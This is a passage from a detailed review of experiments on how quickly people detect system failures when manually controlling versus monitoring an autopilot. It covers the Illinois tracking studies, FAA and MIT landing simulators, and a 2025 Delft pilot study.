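"Slightly" seems to understate the difference. With no second task, controllers caught about 14 of every 30 failures and monitors caught about 21. The gap varied a good deal between participants. One caught 50% of failures when controlling and 83% when monitoring, with few false alarms in either role. Another caught 77% when controlling and 83% when monitoring, but gave more than twice as many false alarms when monitoring, so sensitivity was about equal in the two roles. Wickens and Kessel found that three of the five participants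 were consistently more accurate when monitoring.

By the standard set out in the first section, neither role was clearly better at detection, because controllers were faster and monitors were more accurate. Wickens and Kessel described the change from controlling to monitoring as a shift towards slower and slightly more accurate responses, but they still wrote of the "superiority" of manual control, which gives more weight to speed. That weighting may be right for a pilot close to the ground. The monitors' results are preferable for a failure that does little harm in its first few seconds but a great deal if nobody ever notices it.

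The controllers gave slightly fewer false alarms than the monitors, so their speed did not come simply from a greater willingness to respond. They seem to have had good evidence of a failure for a short time, and if they did not act on it then, they often missed the failure.

The average latencies also depend on the six-second limit. If a controller would have noticed five failures after 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 seconds, the limit turns the last two into misses and lowers the average latency from 4.2 seconds to 2. Controllers missed more failures than monitors, so the limit may have made their advantage in speed look larger than it was. Some hits must also have been lucky, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.12, about one six-second interval in eight would contain a response even if the person had noticed nothing.

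The significance level also overstates the evidence. The t value for the difference in latency was between 5 and 6. With five participants, and therefore four degrees of freedom, that gives p < .01. Reaching .001 would take a t value above 7, even in a one-sided test. Wickens and Kessel must have counted several measurements from each person as separate observations. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its significance level, since all five participants were slower as monitors. If role made no difference, this would happen one time in 32.

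### Workload did not explain the disagreement

Adding the second task made detection slower and less accurate in both roles, by about the same amount. Making that task more difficult had a less clear effect on detection. Monitors became less accurate, but responses in both roles became slightly faster on average, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from haste. The participants' own tracking got worse both when the second task was added and when it became more difficult, which shows that the difficult setting took up more of their capacity.

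Wickens and Kessel explained this pattern by proposing that people have separate resources for perceiving and for responding. Adding the second task gave participants more to watch and more to do with their hands. The difficult setting demanded more hand movements but little more watching, so it interfered with steering more than with noticing failures. The same idea could explain why controllers coped so well with the extra work of steering. Wickens and Kessel also offered a simpler explanation, that controllers already had to follow the cursor closely to steer it, which is much of the work of detecting a failure.

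The controllers' advantage in speed did not shrink under the extra load, so workload alone was a poor explanation for the disagreement between Young and Ephrath. Wickens and Kessel then considered the type of failure. Young's changes in order, like their own, forced controllers to steer differently, but Ephrath's gradual deviations from the flight path did not.

This conclusion depends on finding no interaction between role and workload, and five participants are too few to establish that. Wickens and Kessel had reported in a 1977 conference paper, based on only three participants, that the controllers' advantage grew as workload increased, but they did not report this interaction with five. With five participants, the gap in hit rate between monitors and controllers was 0.21 with no second task, 0.24 with the easy one and 0.17 with the difficult one, and there is no way to tell whether those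 differences are meaningful.

### Looking for the controllers' extra information

Wickens and Kessel thought controllers were faster because they could feel their own steering change as they adapted to the failure. They recorded the error and the stick movements about 17 times a second and used these records in three analyses.

First, they lined up the records so that every failure began at time zero, and averaged them separately for detected and missed failures. When participants monitored, the error rose more after failures they went on to detect than after those they missed, as one would expect if monitors relied on the visible error. When participants controlled, the error rose less, and by about the same amount whether or not they noticed the failure. They also moved the stick faster after a failure. Controllers were therefore adapting, and they had proprioceptive information about the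 change before they responded.

The controllers may not have used the information available to them. The second analysis, a multiple regression, came closer to showing whether they did by testing which measurements predicted how soon people responded. Wickens and Kessel included the error, its rate of change, the speed of the stick and the speed of the cursor at several moments after each failure. For monitors, the best predictors were the error and its rate of change 0.6 seconds after the failure, followed by the rate of change at 2.4 seconds. For controllers, the best predictor was the error at 1.2 seconds, followed by the speed of the stick at 0.6 seconds. People tended to respond faster when these values were larger.

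The stick added little to the prediction, however. Its correlation with latency was −0.17 after allowing for the other predictors, which accounts for about 3% of the remaining variation. Some of that correlation may reflect visual information, because a visible error also prompts a faster stick movement. The three best predictors together had a multiple correlation of 0.52 with latency in each role, so they explained about 27% of the variation in response time.

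For the third analysis, Wickens and Kessel plotted the whole distribution of latencies for each role, as the proportion of failures detected by each moment after onset. The controllers' curve climbed steeply at first, bent sharply at about 1 to 1.3 seconds and then climbed more slowly. The monitors' curve had no such bend. They attributed the steep part of the controllers' curve to proprioceptive information and the later part to the error on the screen. The later part was less steep than the monitors' curve, which makes sense if controllers were correcting part of the error.

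This is the best of the three pieces of evidence that controllers had extra information early on. It also removes part of the worry about the time limit, because ending each failure at six seconds could not have produced a bend in the first second and a half. The second task lowered the curves in both roles but left their slopes about the same, which suggests that it reduced the overall quality of people's information, not how fast they gathered it.

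### Feeling the hand or knowing the input

The early responses may have another source. Pulling a trigger takes a few tenths of a second after the decision to pull it, so a response at 1.2 seconds must depend on evidence from roughly the first second. Full adaptation takes longer than that, so the controller has had little time to start steering differently and can feel little change in the steering.

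A person can make Miller and Elkind's comparison between the expected and the actual response before adapting to the failure. In the example from the previous section, a person holds the stick one unit to the right. The failed system lags behind the normal one by 0.6t − 0.3t² centimetres after t seconds. The gap is largest, at 0.3 cm, after one second, and it disappears after two. Someone who knows how they have just moved the stick could notice the cursor's slow response long before learning to compensate. This evidence would be strong early and then fade for a while, much like the controllers' curve. Real steering is never this steady, so the match in timing is only suggestive.

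Wickens and Kessel attributed little of their result to the internal model, because the same people served in both roles and could use what they had learned as controllers when they were monitors. They expected a larger advantage for controllers if separate groups took the two roles, and they later found one. But the comparison requires the input as well as a good internal model, and only controllers know the input directly. The experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing one's input from that of feeling one's steering change, because controllers had both and monitors had neither.

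An experiment in Japan from the same period shows that feeling a system move can help people notice a change in it. Hata and Takeda (1978), in *An experimental study on the effects of body sensory information*, changed the gain of a system that included a motor-driven rotating chair. Controllers who could feel the motion detected the changes more often and adapted faster than controllers of an equivalent simulation who had only visual information. The benefit was greatest for detection. But someone who sat in the chair and only monitored the system would feel the motion too, so the finding supports giving people more than visual information without showing that they have to control the system themselves.

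### Limits of the design

Wickens and Kessel asked for more data to confirm the trends. Apart from the number of participants, the main limitation is how often failures occurred. Participants faced one every 30 seconds, in runs of two and a half minutes, so they had no time to become bored or start trusting the autopilot. An airline pilot or a driver, by contrast, may watch a system work properly for months. The result therefore applies to attentive monitors who expect a failure at any moment. The experiment did not test how well people perform in either role when failures are rare.

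The participants also knew what kind of failure to expect, since the system always failed in the same way. Results for one change in dynamics do not necessarily hold for another. In her thesis, van Ham used the pitch-tracking experiment from the previous section to test a model from around 1970, which uses fixed limits on the error and its rate of change to predict when people will notice a change. Its developers had set the limits using simulated failures in a vertical take-off aircraft. Only 1% of her participants' responses agreed with the model, and limits based on each person's normal tracking did much better. People seem to judge a change against what is normal for the system they are using, so the latencies from Illinois should not be applied directly to an aircraft or a car.

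The autopilot may have helped the monitors. It probably became unstable after each failure, which would have made the failure easier to see the longer it lasted. Automation that partly compensates for a failure, or that steers the failed system smoothly but badly, would give monitors less evidence of the failure. They might then lose their advantage in accuracy and also be slower, as Young's monitors were when they watched a person who adapted.

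### Recovery was not measured

Pulling the trigger restored the normal dynamics, so participants never had to diagnose a failure or take over from the autopilot, which steered throughout the monitoring runs.

The averaged records show controllers beginning to recover, as they started to adapt and kept the error smaller than the autopilot did. This can't be compared with recovery by monitors, because no monitor took control. To make that comparison, the experimenters would have had to leave the system in its failed state after the trigger, have the monitor take the stick, and time how long the error took to return to normal. Young's published comparison has the same gap, at least as Wickens and Kessel describe it, because another person was steering while the monitor watched.

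Later writers have nevertheless credited this work with findings about recovery. Gawron writes that the Illinois experiments consistently showed monitors to be slower both to detect a failure and to recover from it, but the results she gives for the individual experiments are all about detection. Merat and colleagues also cite the 1979 article for both claims. Monitors may well be worse at recovering, but only experiments in which they take over can show that.

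The slower detection also doesn't show that monitors recovered poorly. Monitors had less time left when they responded, but controllers missed more failures and may not have dealt with those at all. Some of those misses may even have been successful recoveries, like the unnoticed adaptations that McDonnell observed.

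## Transfer and interference experiments at Illinois, 1978 to 1982

In the first Illinois experiment, the same five people served as both controllers and monitors, so it was hard to tell how much of the controllers' advantage came from a better internal model of the system. In their next experiment, Kessel and Wickens kept the tracking task and the failure but gave the two roles to separate groups, some of which later switched roles. This let them measure transfer of training, the effect of practice in one task on later performance in another. They presented the results at a conference in 1978 and published them in a journal as *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982).

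### Three groups over six days

The participants were right-handed male students who came to the laboratory on six consecutive days. One group controlled the system for three days and then monitored it for three, another monitored first and then controlled, and the third monitored on all six days. The conference paper's abstract gives sixteen participants, but its method section and the journal article give eighteen. Eighteen fits the statistics, because comparisons between two groups have ten degrees of freedom, which means twelve people in two groups, or six in each of the three.

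Participants spent the first day in each role training. They practised steering or watching both the normal and the failed system, and then detecting the change from one to the other. On each of the next two days they completed 15 runs of 150 seconds. In ten of these runs they also did the Critical Task from the first experiment, at an easy or a difficult setting. Each run had about five failures, so each person encountered about 150 over the two test days, compared with 90 in each role in the first experiment. The trigger and the six-second limit worked as before.

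### One score for speed and accuracy

Kessel and Wickens combined accuracy and latency in a single score:

score = 10 × (area under the ROC curve) − (latency in seconds)

Someone who guesses and takes 5 seconds scores 0, and someone who detects every failure instantly, without false alarms, would score 10. The observer in the first section's example reached an area of 0.70 after 2 seconds when told to be quick, and 0.85 after 4 seconds when told to be sure. The scores are 7.0 − 2 = 5.0 and 8.5 − 4 = 4.5, so the quick session counts as slightly better.

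That result depends on the weights, under which an extra 0.1 of area counts exactly as much as one second of latency. If the area counted twice as much, the scores would be 12 and 13, and the careful session would have the better score. Kessel and Wickens called the units somewhat arbitrary, although they based them on how much latencies and areas varied in their data.

### Controllers were faster and more accurate

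The main result does not depend on the weights. During the first three days, controllers detected failures sooner and more accurately than monitors (p < .01 for each difference), so controlling was clearly better by the standard set out in the first section. In the first experiment, controllers had been faster but had missed more failures.

The gap between controllers and monitors in the combined score was about five times as large as in the first experiment. Some of this increase comes from the way the score combines speed and accuracy. If controllers are 0.7 seconds faster than monitors but their area is 0.05 lower, the lower area subtracts 0.5 and their advantage is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If they are again 0.7 seconds faster but their area is 0.03 higher, the higher area adds 0.3 and their advantage is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. The advantage is then five times as large, although the difference in speed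 is the same and the difference in accuracy has changed only modestly. The fivefold figure is therefore a poor guide to how much sooner a controller would notice a failure.

### Why separate groups widened the gap

The gap between controllers and monitors widened because the controllers did better than those in the first experiment. The monitors did about as well as the earlier ones, although Kessel and Wickens had expected them to do worse without an internal model built up by controlling.

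To explain this, Kessel and Wickens suggested that learning both roles together had held back the controllers in the first experiment. People tend to rely on what they see when it conflicts with what they feel. Participants who also monitored had learned to look for visual signs of a failure, and when they controlled, they may have kept looking for those signs and made less use of what they felt through the hand. The controllers in the new experiment had not formed this habit. On this view, people build a separate internal model for each role, and each model works best when they learn it without interference from the other role.

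The explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment. If a habit of looking for visual signs makes people worse controllers, those who monitored for three days before they controlled should have done worse than those who controlled from the start, but they did at least as well. The interference might arise only when people learn both roles at the same time, as participants did in the first experiment, but Kessel and Wickens did not test this.

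The comparison between the two experiments is also weak evidence. It involves only five student pilots and six other students, who had encountered more failures in the role. The controllers' score improved, but the difference (t = 2.18, nine degrees of freedom) is significant at the .05 level only in a one-sided test. The differences between groups within the new experiment are better evidence about the internal model.

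### What carried over from one role to the other

People who had controlled for three days were better monitors afterwards than people without that experience. The difference was significant at p < .05 in the runs without a second task. Practice at monitoring helped later control much less. People who had monitored first were better controllers on the first test day than those with no earlier practice, but the advantage had disappeared by the second day and was not statistically reliable overall.

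The benefit of manual experience to monitors must come from something they learned while controlling, because a monitor's hand does not steer the system and so gives no proprioceptive information about it. This benefit is the best evidence in these experiments that the internal model matters. Monitors may have learned, for example, how promptly the cursor normally responds to a correction. The autopilot responded to the visible error by a fixed rule, so a monitor who knew the system well could estimate what the autopilot had just done and notice that the cursor was slow to respond. According to the abstract of the journal article, monitors with manual experience rely on different perceptual cues from monitors without it.

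A good internal model explained only part of the difference between the roles. During the last three days, when both groups had experience of both roles, the people now controlling still did better than those who had controlled earlier and were now monitoring, although the gap was smaller than before. Something available only during controlling must also have helped, either the feel of the stick or knowledge of one's own inputs.

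Kessel and Wickens concluded that people develop relatively independent internal models in the two roles, and that performance in one role is an unreliable guide to performance in the other. Fully independent models would have produced no transfer in either direction. The results fit better with the idea that a controller learns much of what a monitor needs to know, while a monitor learns only a little of what a controller can use.

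### Familiarity as a rival explanation

General familiarity with the experiment seems unlikely to explain why the monitors who had controlled first did better. They had already spent three days in the laboratory, so they knew the display, the trigger, the second task and the kind of failure to expect. Kessel and Wickens included the group that monitored throughout to test whether this familiarity helped. Its members had just as much time to get used to the experiment, but they did no better in their second three days than people who were monitoring for the first time.

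The control group had only six people, so a moderate benefit from practice could have gone unnoticed. Three days of monitoring brought no lasting benefit, which is odd because monitors did improve from the first test day to the second. One possible reason is boredom. The control group watched the same display for six days, whereas the others changed roles halfway through, and the new task may have renewed their interest. A group that controlled a different system for the first three days would have been useful, because its members would have changed roles without learning the dynamics they later had to monitor.

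No group controlled on all six days, so the experiment also cannot show how well monitoring prepares people to control, compared with the same amount of practice at controlling.

### A joystick without resistance

A longer technical report from December 1978 included a second experiment, which Gawron summarises. It tested whether controllers notice failures through the force of the stick against the hand. A spring-centred stick pushes back harder the further it moves, so people can feel how far they have pushed it. Participants did the tracking task with a joystick that had either 520 grams of resistance or none. Kessel and Wickens expected people using the free-moving stick to be worse at detecting failures, but they were not.

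The result is evidence against an effect of force feedback, which is only one kind of proprioceptive information. People using a stick without resistance can still feel where their hand is and how fast it is moving. They also know what movement they intended to make, but this knowledge is not proprioceptive because it does not depend on sensing the hand. Gawron does not report the number of participants or the size of the difference in results between the sticks, so force may still have a small effect.

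Controllers' knowledge of their own input now looks like the more promising explanation. They would still have that knowledge after the resistance was removed, and it also fits the timing of their early responses in the first experiment. An experimenter could separate it from the feel of movement by having monitors rest a hand on a stick that the autopilot moves, so that they feel every input without choosing it. The feel of movement would be enough if these monitors detected failures as well as controllers did, but the controllers' advantage would depend on choosing the input if the monitors did no better than ordinary ones.

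### Mental arithmetic and a second tracking task

Wickens and Kessel next asked what kind of attention controlling and monitoring each require. In an experiment published in 1980, people controlled or monitored while doing one of two other tasks, the Critical Task or a task that combined mental arithmetic with memory. According to *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, the Critical Task impaired failure detection only in controllers, and the arithmetic task impaired it only in monitors. Overall, controllers again detected failures faster and more accurately.

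This crossed pattern is hard to explain if people have a single supply of attention, because whichever task took more of it would do more harm in both roles. Wickens and Kessel explained the pattern with their earlier idea of separate resources, now divided into one for perceiving and thinking and another for responding. Monitoring competes with arithmetic for the first, and controlling competes with the Critical Task for the second. Tasks can also interfere because they involve the same kind of material, but that would have led to the opposite result for monitors, because their display and the Critical Task are both spatial, while arithmetic is mainly verbal.

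The idea became part of a broader theory of attention. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Wickens describes how it merged with a mathematical theory by David Navon and Daniel Gopher. The combined model predicts how much two tasks will interfere with each other, based on their difficulty, the resources they share and how people divide their effort between them.

The effect of the Critical Task was less consistent across the Illinois experiments than one would expect from the theory. It widened the controllers' advantage in Wickens and Kessel's conference paper, which tested three people, but not in the first full experiment. In the transfer experiment, it harmed controllers more than monitors overall. It did not harm monitors during the first three days, but it harmed them about as much as controllers during the last three.

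That last change is puzzling because Kessel and Wickens describe the loss as common to the monitoring groups in the last three days, and one of those groups had never controlled the system. A second steering task may have kept monitors who had controlled the system from imagining the corrections they would make, but this would not explain the loss in the group that had never controlled it. Longer practice may have changed how people monitored, or the groups may have been too small to give a stable pattern. The 1980 result for arithmetic does not have this problem, although it comes from a single experiment.

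### Locating the load of monitoring

John Micalizzi, a master's student at Illinois, used another method to find out which resources monitoring takes up. Micalizzi and Wickens (1980) reported the experiment in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, and it was also the subject of Micalizzi's 1981 thesis. It built on the work of the psychologist Saul Sternberg, who treated a quick decision as a series of stages, such as perceiving an item, comparing it with memory, choosing a response and carrying it out. The reaction time is the sum of the stage times. If two complications affect different stages, the delays they cause should therefore add up, but if both affect the same stage, the combined delay should be larger than the sum.

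Eight students watched an autopilot keep a cursor on a target that moved from side to side. In each failure, the system changed from first-order to second-order dynamics over ten seconds, more gradually than in the earlier experiments. Before each run, the students memorised a pattern of dots. During the run, patterns appeared in the middle of the screen, and the students pressed one of two keys to show whether each matched the memorised one. In some runs, a grid of lines over the patterns made them harder to see. In others, the students had to press both keys in the right order, 0.3 to 0.6 seconds apart, which made responding harder.

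The table gives average reaction times to the patterns, in seconds. The averages combine two conditions that differed in how fast the simulated gusts varied.

| Version of the pattern task | Alone | While monitoring | Delay from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Grid over the patterns | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Two keys in order | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

The grid slowed people by 0.07 seconds when they did the pattern task alone and by 0.13 seconds when they were also monitoring. This interaction was significant (p < .01) and suggests that monitoring and seeing the masked patterns draw on the same resource. The second key press added 0.06 seconds when people did the pattern task alone and only 0.03 seconds when they were also monitoring, so there was no sign that monitoring competed for the resources used in responding.

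The smaller amount of time added by the second key press does not quite fit the method, which predicts the same 0.06 seconds in both cases if the two tasks use different resources. Micalizzi and Wickens treated a smaller increase as equivalent to an equal one, though they acknowledged that it is harder to interpret. They also reviewed eleven earlier investigations that had used reaction times in this way and found some consistent trends, along with mixed results and too few data on tasks that were harder to see.

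This interpretation also depends on people having monitored equally well with and without the pattern task. Otherwise, they could have been slow on the masked patterns because they were giving more attention to the autopilot. To check this, Micalizzi and Wickens compared detection times and false alarms. On average, participants detected failures slightly faster with the pattern task than without it. Micalizzi and Wickens attribute this to higher arousal, since watching a slow display alone may have been dull. But average false alarms also rose from 0.14 to 0.34, so the faster detections could also reflect a greater willingness to respond. Micalizzi and Wickens did not report how many failures people missed, and any increase in misses with the pattern task would not show up in the detection times.

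The experiment supports the 1980 theory's claims about perception better than its claims about thinking. Wickens and Micalizzi had earlier varied memory load during monitoring, and *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* describes the preliminary results as inconclusive. The thesis also mentions an experiment in which a higher control order made tracking compete for perceptual and central resources, with no sign of a greater demand on responding. Controlling a system therefore takes more than hand movements, especially when the operator has to anticipate what the system will do.

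### Automation shifts the workload

Wickens and Kessel concluded from their dual-task results that automation may not reduce total workload, and that it "merely shifts the locus of processing demands" (quoted in Gawron). The operator's hands are free, but watching for failures requires perception and thought.

This matters for what the operator does with the time saved. Suppose a pilot engages the autopilot and then works out how much fuel will remain at the destination. In the 1980 experiment, mental arithmetic made people monitoring the system worse at detecting failures. A simple manual job would be a safer addition, provided the pilot could do it without looking away. A pilot flying by hand might manage the calculation more easily than a second job that needed careful hand movements.

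The experiments show that monitoring makes different demands from controlling, not that it is as much work. Automation can both shift the workload and reduce it. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* warns that measuring workload with a second task that mainly occupies the hands may suggest that the operator has plenty of capacity left, even when monitoring loads perception heavily.

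### Manual practice before monitoring

The people who controlled the system for three days and then monitored it became better monitors than those who monitored throughout, although both groups spent the same amount of time in the laboratory. This comparison is the most useful one for training because it suggests that an instructor with limited hours could prepare people to monitor a system by having them steer it themselves, even if their later job will only be to watch it.

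During manual practice in this experiment, participants steered both the normal and the failed system and tried to detect the change between them, so ordinary steering of a system that never fails may not bring the same benefit. The failure was a change in dynamics, which steering should teach people to recognise, so manual practice might help less with a slow deviation from a flight path or a faulty instrument. The monitors had also controlled the system only days earlier, so the result is weak evidence about operators who last steered one years ago.

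Operators cannot train this way on some systems. Micalizzi and Wickens point out that a system may respond too slowly, or be too unstable, for a person to control it without automatic help. Its operators could still practise on the parts that people can control.

These experiments support manual practice as preparation for detecting a failure. They do not show whether it also improves recovery, because no monitor had to take over. Practice would probably help with corrective control, because participants who had controlled first had already steered the failed system. Someone who had only monitored would have to learn to steer it during the takeover.

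## Flight simulator experiments with pilots

In the tracking experiments at Illinois, people noticed a failure sooner when they controlled the system than when they monitored it, but two early flight simulator experiments with professional pilots found that those who monitored did better. Landing an aircraft on instruments takes much more work than keeping a cursor on a target, and the pilots also faced different kinds of failure from those in the tracking experiments.

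### Autopilot failures close to the ground

*Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968) is a study of automatic landings in very poor visibility, done for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Eighteen airline pilots, who averaged more than 16,000 hours of flying experience, each flew 39 approaches in a Boeing 707-720B simulator. The cabin did not move and its windows were frosted, so the pilots had to rely on their instruments alone.

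On 432 of the approaches, the autopilot failed in either pitch (nose up or down) or roll (banking left or right). Half of these failures were passive, meaning the autopilot stopped responding in that axis. The other half were "softover" failures, in which the autopilot slowly moved the control column or wheel when it should not have. Pilots had to call out the failure and disconnect the autopilot in the failed axis. If they did not notice the failure within 30 seconds, it counted as a miss.

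The pilots had one of three levels of warning. The lowest level had only the small flags that appear on an instrument when it stops working, and these do not show autopilot failures. The second level added a general caution light, and the third added a panel showing which axis had failed. Each miss count in the table is out of 72 failures.

| Warning | Passive failures missed | Response time, passive | Softover failures missed | Response time, softover |
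|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument flags only | 21 | 15.7 s | 2 | 7.2 s |
| Caution light | 16 | 14.3 s | 2 | 6.8 s |
| Caution light and panel | 2 | 8.4 s | 1 | 7.2 s |

In total, pilots missed 39 of 216 passive failures and 5 of 216 softover failures. Vreuls and colleagues explained that the absence of a necessary control action is harder to notice than an abnormal action. In a softover failure in pitch, the column moved half an inch per second, or about three inches in the six seconds that pilots took to respond. After a passive failure in pitch, the column did not move, and the nose had moved only about 0.6 degrees by the time the pilots responded.

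These delays matter near the ground. Without a caution light, the aircraft descended an average of 146 feet between a passive failure and the pilot's response. If the autopilot had failed at 200 feet, an average descent would have left the aircraft 54 feet above the ground when the pilot responded.

The caution light alone made little difference because pilots still had to find out what was wrong. The panel had a red button for the failed axis, and pressing it disconnected the autopilot in that axis. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since every pilot first flew the approaches without the caution light. But it cannot explain the panel's advantage over the light alone, because half the pilots used the panel before the light and half after.

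Pilots missed passive failures in pitch most often (22 of 108). Vreuls and colleagues give average response times of 12.6 seconds for pitch and 13.0 seconds for roll, which did not differ significantly, although Gawron writes that pilots took longest to detect passive failures in pitch. The times include more than detection, because the clock stopped only when the pilot had identified the failed axis and disconnected it. In 12 of the 432 failures, the pilot named the wrong axis, disconnected the wrong one or switched off the whole autopilot.

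### Flying one axis by hand

All of these failures occurred while the pilots were monitoring. The comparison with controlling comes from a second set of failures, in the instruments. After disconnecting a failed axis, the pilot flew that axis by hand while the autopilot flew the other. At least 20 seconds later, an instrument failed. Usually a flag appeared on it, but sometimes the instrument that showed pitch and bank became unreliable without any flag. On other approaches, an instrument failed while the autopilot was still flying both axes.

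Pilots who were only monitoring missed 2 of 216 instrument failures. Those flying pitch by hand missed 24 of 216, and those flying roll by hand missed 34. When pilots noticed a failure, their response times were about the same in all three conditions.

This is good evidence that hand-flying takes attention away from other instruments, but it is a one-sided comparison of controlling and monitoring. A pilot cannot feel a warning flag through the control column, so hand-flying could take up attention without providing the extra information that seems to have helped controllers at Illinois.

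The order of the failures is another problem. Pilots who were flying by hand had always just dealt with an autopilot failure, while those who were monitoring had not. The pilots flying by hand may have missed the second failure partly because they were still thinking about the first. To separate this effect from that of flying by hand, an experiment would need some pilots to deal with a first failure and then go back to monitoring, for example by switching to a spare autopilot.

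The experiment also recorded what pilots did after noticing a failure. If an instrument they needed for hand-flying had failed, the rules required them to abandon the landing and climb away. In 70 of the 432 approaches with one axis under manual control, they landed anyway. Most wrong responses came from pilots who detected a failure but misidentified the flag. In 13 approaches, pilots monitoring the autopilot also landed when they should have climbed away, because they had missed an earlier passive failure and believed that the autopilot was still flying both axes.

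Hand-flying was very difficult in this simulator. About 70% of the automatic landings met all the criteria for a successful touchdown, compared with 17% when pilots controlled pitch by hand and 6% when they controlled roll. The pilots were therefore under a much heavier load than people doing a simple tracking task.

### Ephrath and Curry's four divisions of control

Ephrath and Curry tested failures in the flight itself. Fifteen professional pilots made simulated landings with no visibility, and the autopilot controlled both axes, one axis or neither. In this experiment, the lateral axis covered movement left and right, and the longitudinal axis covered the descent. There were thus four divisions of control:

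- autopilot in both axes
- pilot in the lateral axis, autopilot in the longitudinal axis
- autopilot in the lateral axis, pilot in the longitudinal axis
- pilot in both axes

Ephrath and Curry tested each division in three wind conditions: no wind, a diagonal tailwind of 5 knots gusting to 15, and a diagonal tailwind of 10 knots gusting to 30. On some approaches, a failure made the aircraft begin to deviate from its path in one axis, and on others nothing failed. To measure workload, they timed the pilots' reactions to an unrelated signal.

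The pilots noticed a failure significantly faster in an axis they were monitoring than in one they were flying by hand. According to Gawron, they missed failures only in hand-flown axes. They took longer to notice lateral failures than longitudinal ones at similar workloads, and stronger wind increased both workload and detection time.

According to Gawron's review, workload rose as the autopilot did more of the flying, but according to Ephrath and Curry's abstract, it fell. A lower workload could partly explain why the pilots who monitored the autopilot did better, whereas in the review's version they did better despite being busier.

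Workload does not seem to be the whole reason, however. When a pilot flies the lateral axis by hand and the autopilot flies the longitudinal axis, the pilot is equally busy before a failure in either axis. If only workload mattered, the pilot should notice both failures equally well, apart from any difference in how conspicuous they are. Testing pilots with the axes swapped controls for that difference, because they then monitor the axis they previously flew and fly the one they monitored. Ephrath and Curry concluded that the pilot's role affected detection separately from workload. If workload had been the only cause, detection time should also have risen steadily with workload, but it did not.

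When pilots shared the flying with the autopilot, they were worse at detecting deviations in the axis they were flying than in the one they were monitoring, even though flying an axis required them to keep looking at its instruments. The most likely explanation is that they corrected the deviation as it developed, as they would correct for a gust. This would have kept the visible error small, whereas nobody was removing the error in the monitored axis. A gradual correction is also hard to feel.

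### Why the results from pilots and tracking tasks differ

The disagreement was within a single research group. Renwick Curry and Laurence Young were among the advisers for Ephrath's doctoral thesis, *Pilot performance in zero-visibility precision approach* (1975), and Young had reported in 1969 that controllers noticed changes much sooner than monitors.

A 1981 chapter by Ephrath and Young brought the two kinds of experiment together. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) cites it for both results. In a single-axis tracking task with a compensatory display, people controlling the system manually noticed a change in its dynamics sooner than people monitoring it. In a fixed simulator of a large jet, people monitoring noticed deviations in heading or pitch from the intended path sooner than people flying manually.

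The type of failure could explain this, because a change in control order forces controllers to steer differently, but a slow deviation from the flight path does not.

Workload is the other main explanation. A pilot landing by hand in gusty wind has to watch several instruments and control the aircraft in more than one axis, and so may have little attention left to notice anything unusual. Rouse's conjecture about useful cues and spare attention combines the two explanations.

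Experimenters have tested the workload explanation more directly than the one about failure type. In the first Illinois experiment, adding a second task did not reduce the controllers' speed advantage. In the landing experiment, role mattered even when workload was comparable. So workload alone probably does not explain the disagreement, although tracking while doing a second task may still be much easier than landing in strong wind.

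Neither group of researchers gave its participants both kinds of failure. The experiments also differed in their participants, displays and controls, so failure type is only one possible reason for the different results. A better test would give the same pilots both kinds of failure in both roles, at more than one level of workload.

### The Delft experiment on engine failure and icing

The 2025 experiment at Delft University of Technology comes closer to this test, because the same pilots faced two different problems in both roles. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues recruited 20 licensed pilots, including nine captains and ten first officers. The pilots flew a moving simulator with the flight characteristics of a Piper Seneca III, a small twin-propeller aircraft. The autopilot could control pitch and roll, but pilots had to set the engine power themselves even when monitoring.

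The experimenters told the pilots that the study's purpose was to judge how realistic the aircraft and the simulated events were. The pilots had to speak as if a co-pilot were present and call out anything unusual. After three practice flights, each pilot made eight flights of 8 to 12 minutes. Four contained the problems of interest. The other four were distractions, two with no problem and two with a blocked tube that affected the instruments. The order of the flights varied between pilots.

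In the first problem, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. The pressure reading for the engine's intake manifold began to fall immediately, and the aircraft tended to turn and bank to the left. When the pilot was monitoring, the autopilot corrected the bank by turning the control wheel to the right, with the wheel reaching 30 degrees after a minute. When the pilot was flying by hand and did nothing, the aircraft banked to 45 degrees within 22 seconds.

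In the second problem, ice made the elevator (the surface on the tail that controls pitch) less effective, and the nose slowly rose. The autopilot countered this by moving the column forward until it reached its limit after 92 seconds. Without further correction, the aircraft then stalled, losing much of its lift. No gauge showed the icing directly, and the cockpit had no indicator for trim, the adjustment that lets a pilot fly without constantly pushing or pulling on the column.

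The table gives the time from the start of each problem until the pilot mentioned that something was wrong. After the flight, pilots named the cue that had first alerted them.

| Problem | Role | Average time | Fastest and slowest | Most common first cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Controlling | 20.8 s | 8 s, 42 s | Aircraft turning or banking (13 of 20) |
| Engine failure | Monitoring | 20.4 s | 9 s, 39 s | Manifold pressure gauge (13 of 20) |
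| Icing | Controlling | 69.8 s | 37 s, 92 s | Nose tending to rise (20 of 20) |
| Icing | Monitoring | 77.7 s | 52 s, 95 s | Movement of the column (12 of 20) |

The pilots noticed the engine failure about equally quickly in both roles (p = .888), but from different cues. As controllers, most noticed that the aircraft kept turning or banking and that they had to correct it. As monitors, most noticed the gauge, and another five noticed that the airspeed was falling. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues suggest that monitoring left more attention free for the secondary instruments. Having to set the engine power may also have helped monitors by giving them a reason to watch the airspeed.

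The pilots noticed the icing about eight seconds sooner when they controlled the aircraft. The p-value was .058, which misses the usual limit of .05. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues called the result marginally significant because they used that label for any p-value below .06. The result is weak evidence that controlling the aircraft helps pilots notice icing sooner, although it is in the direction the researchers had predicted.

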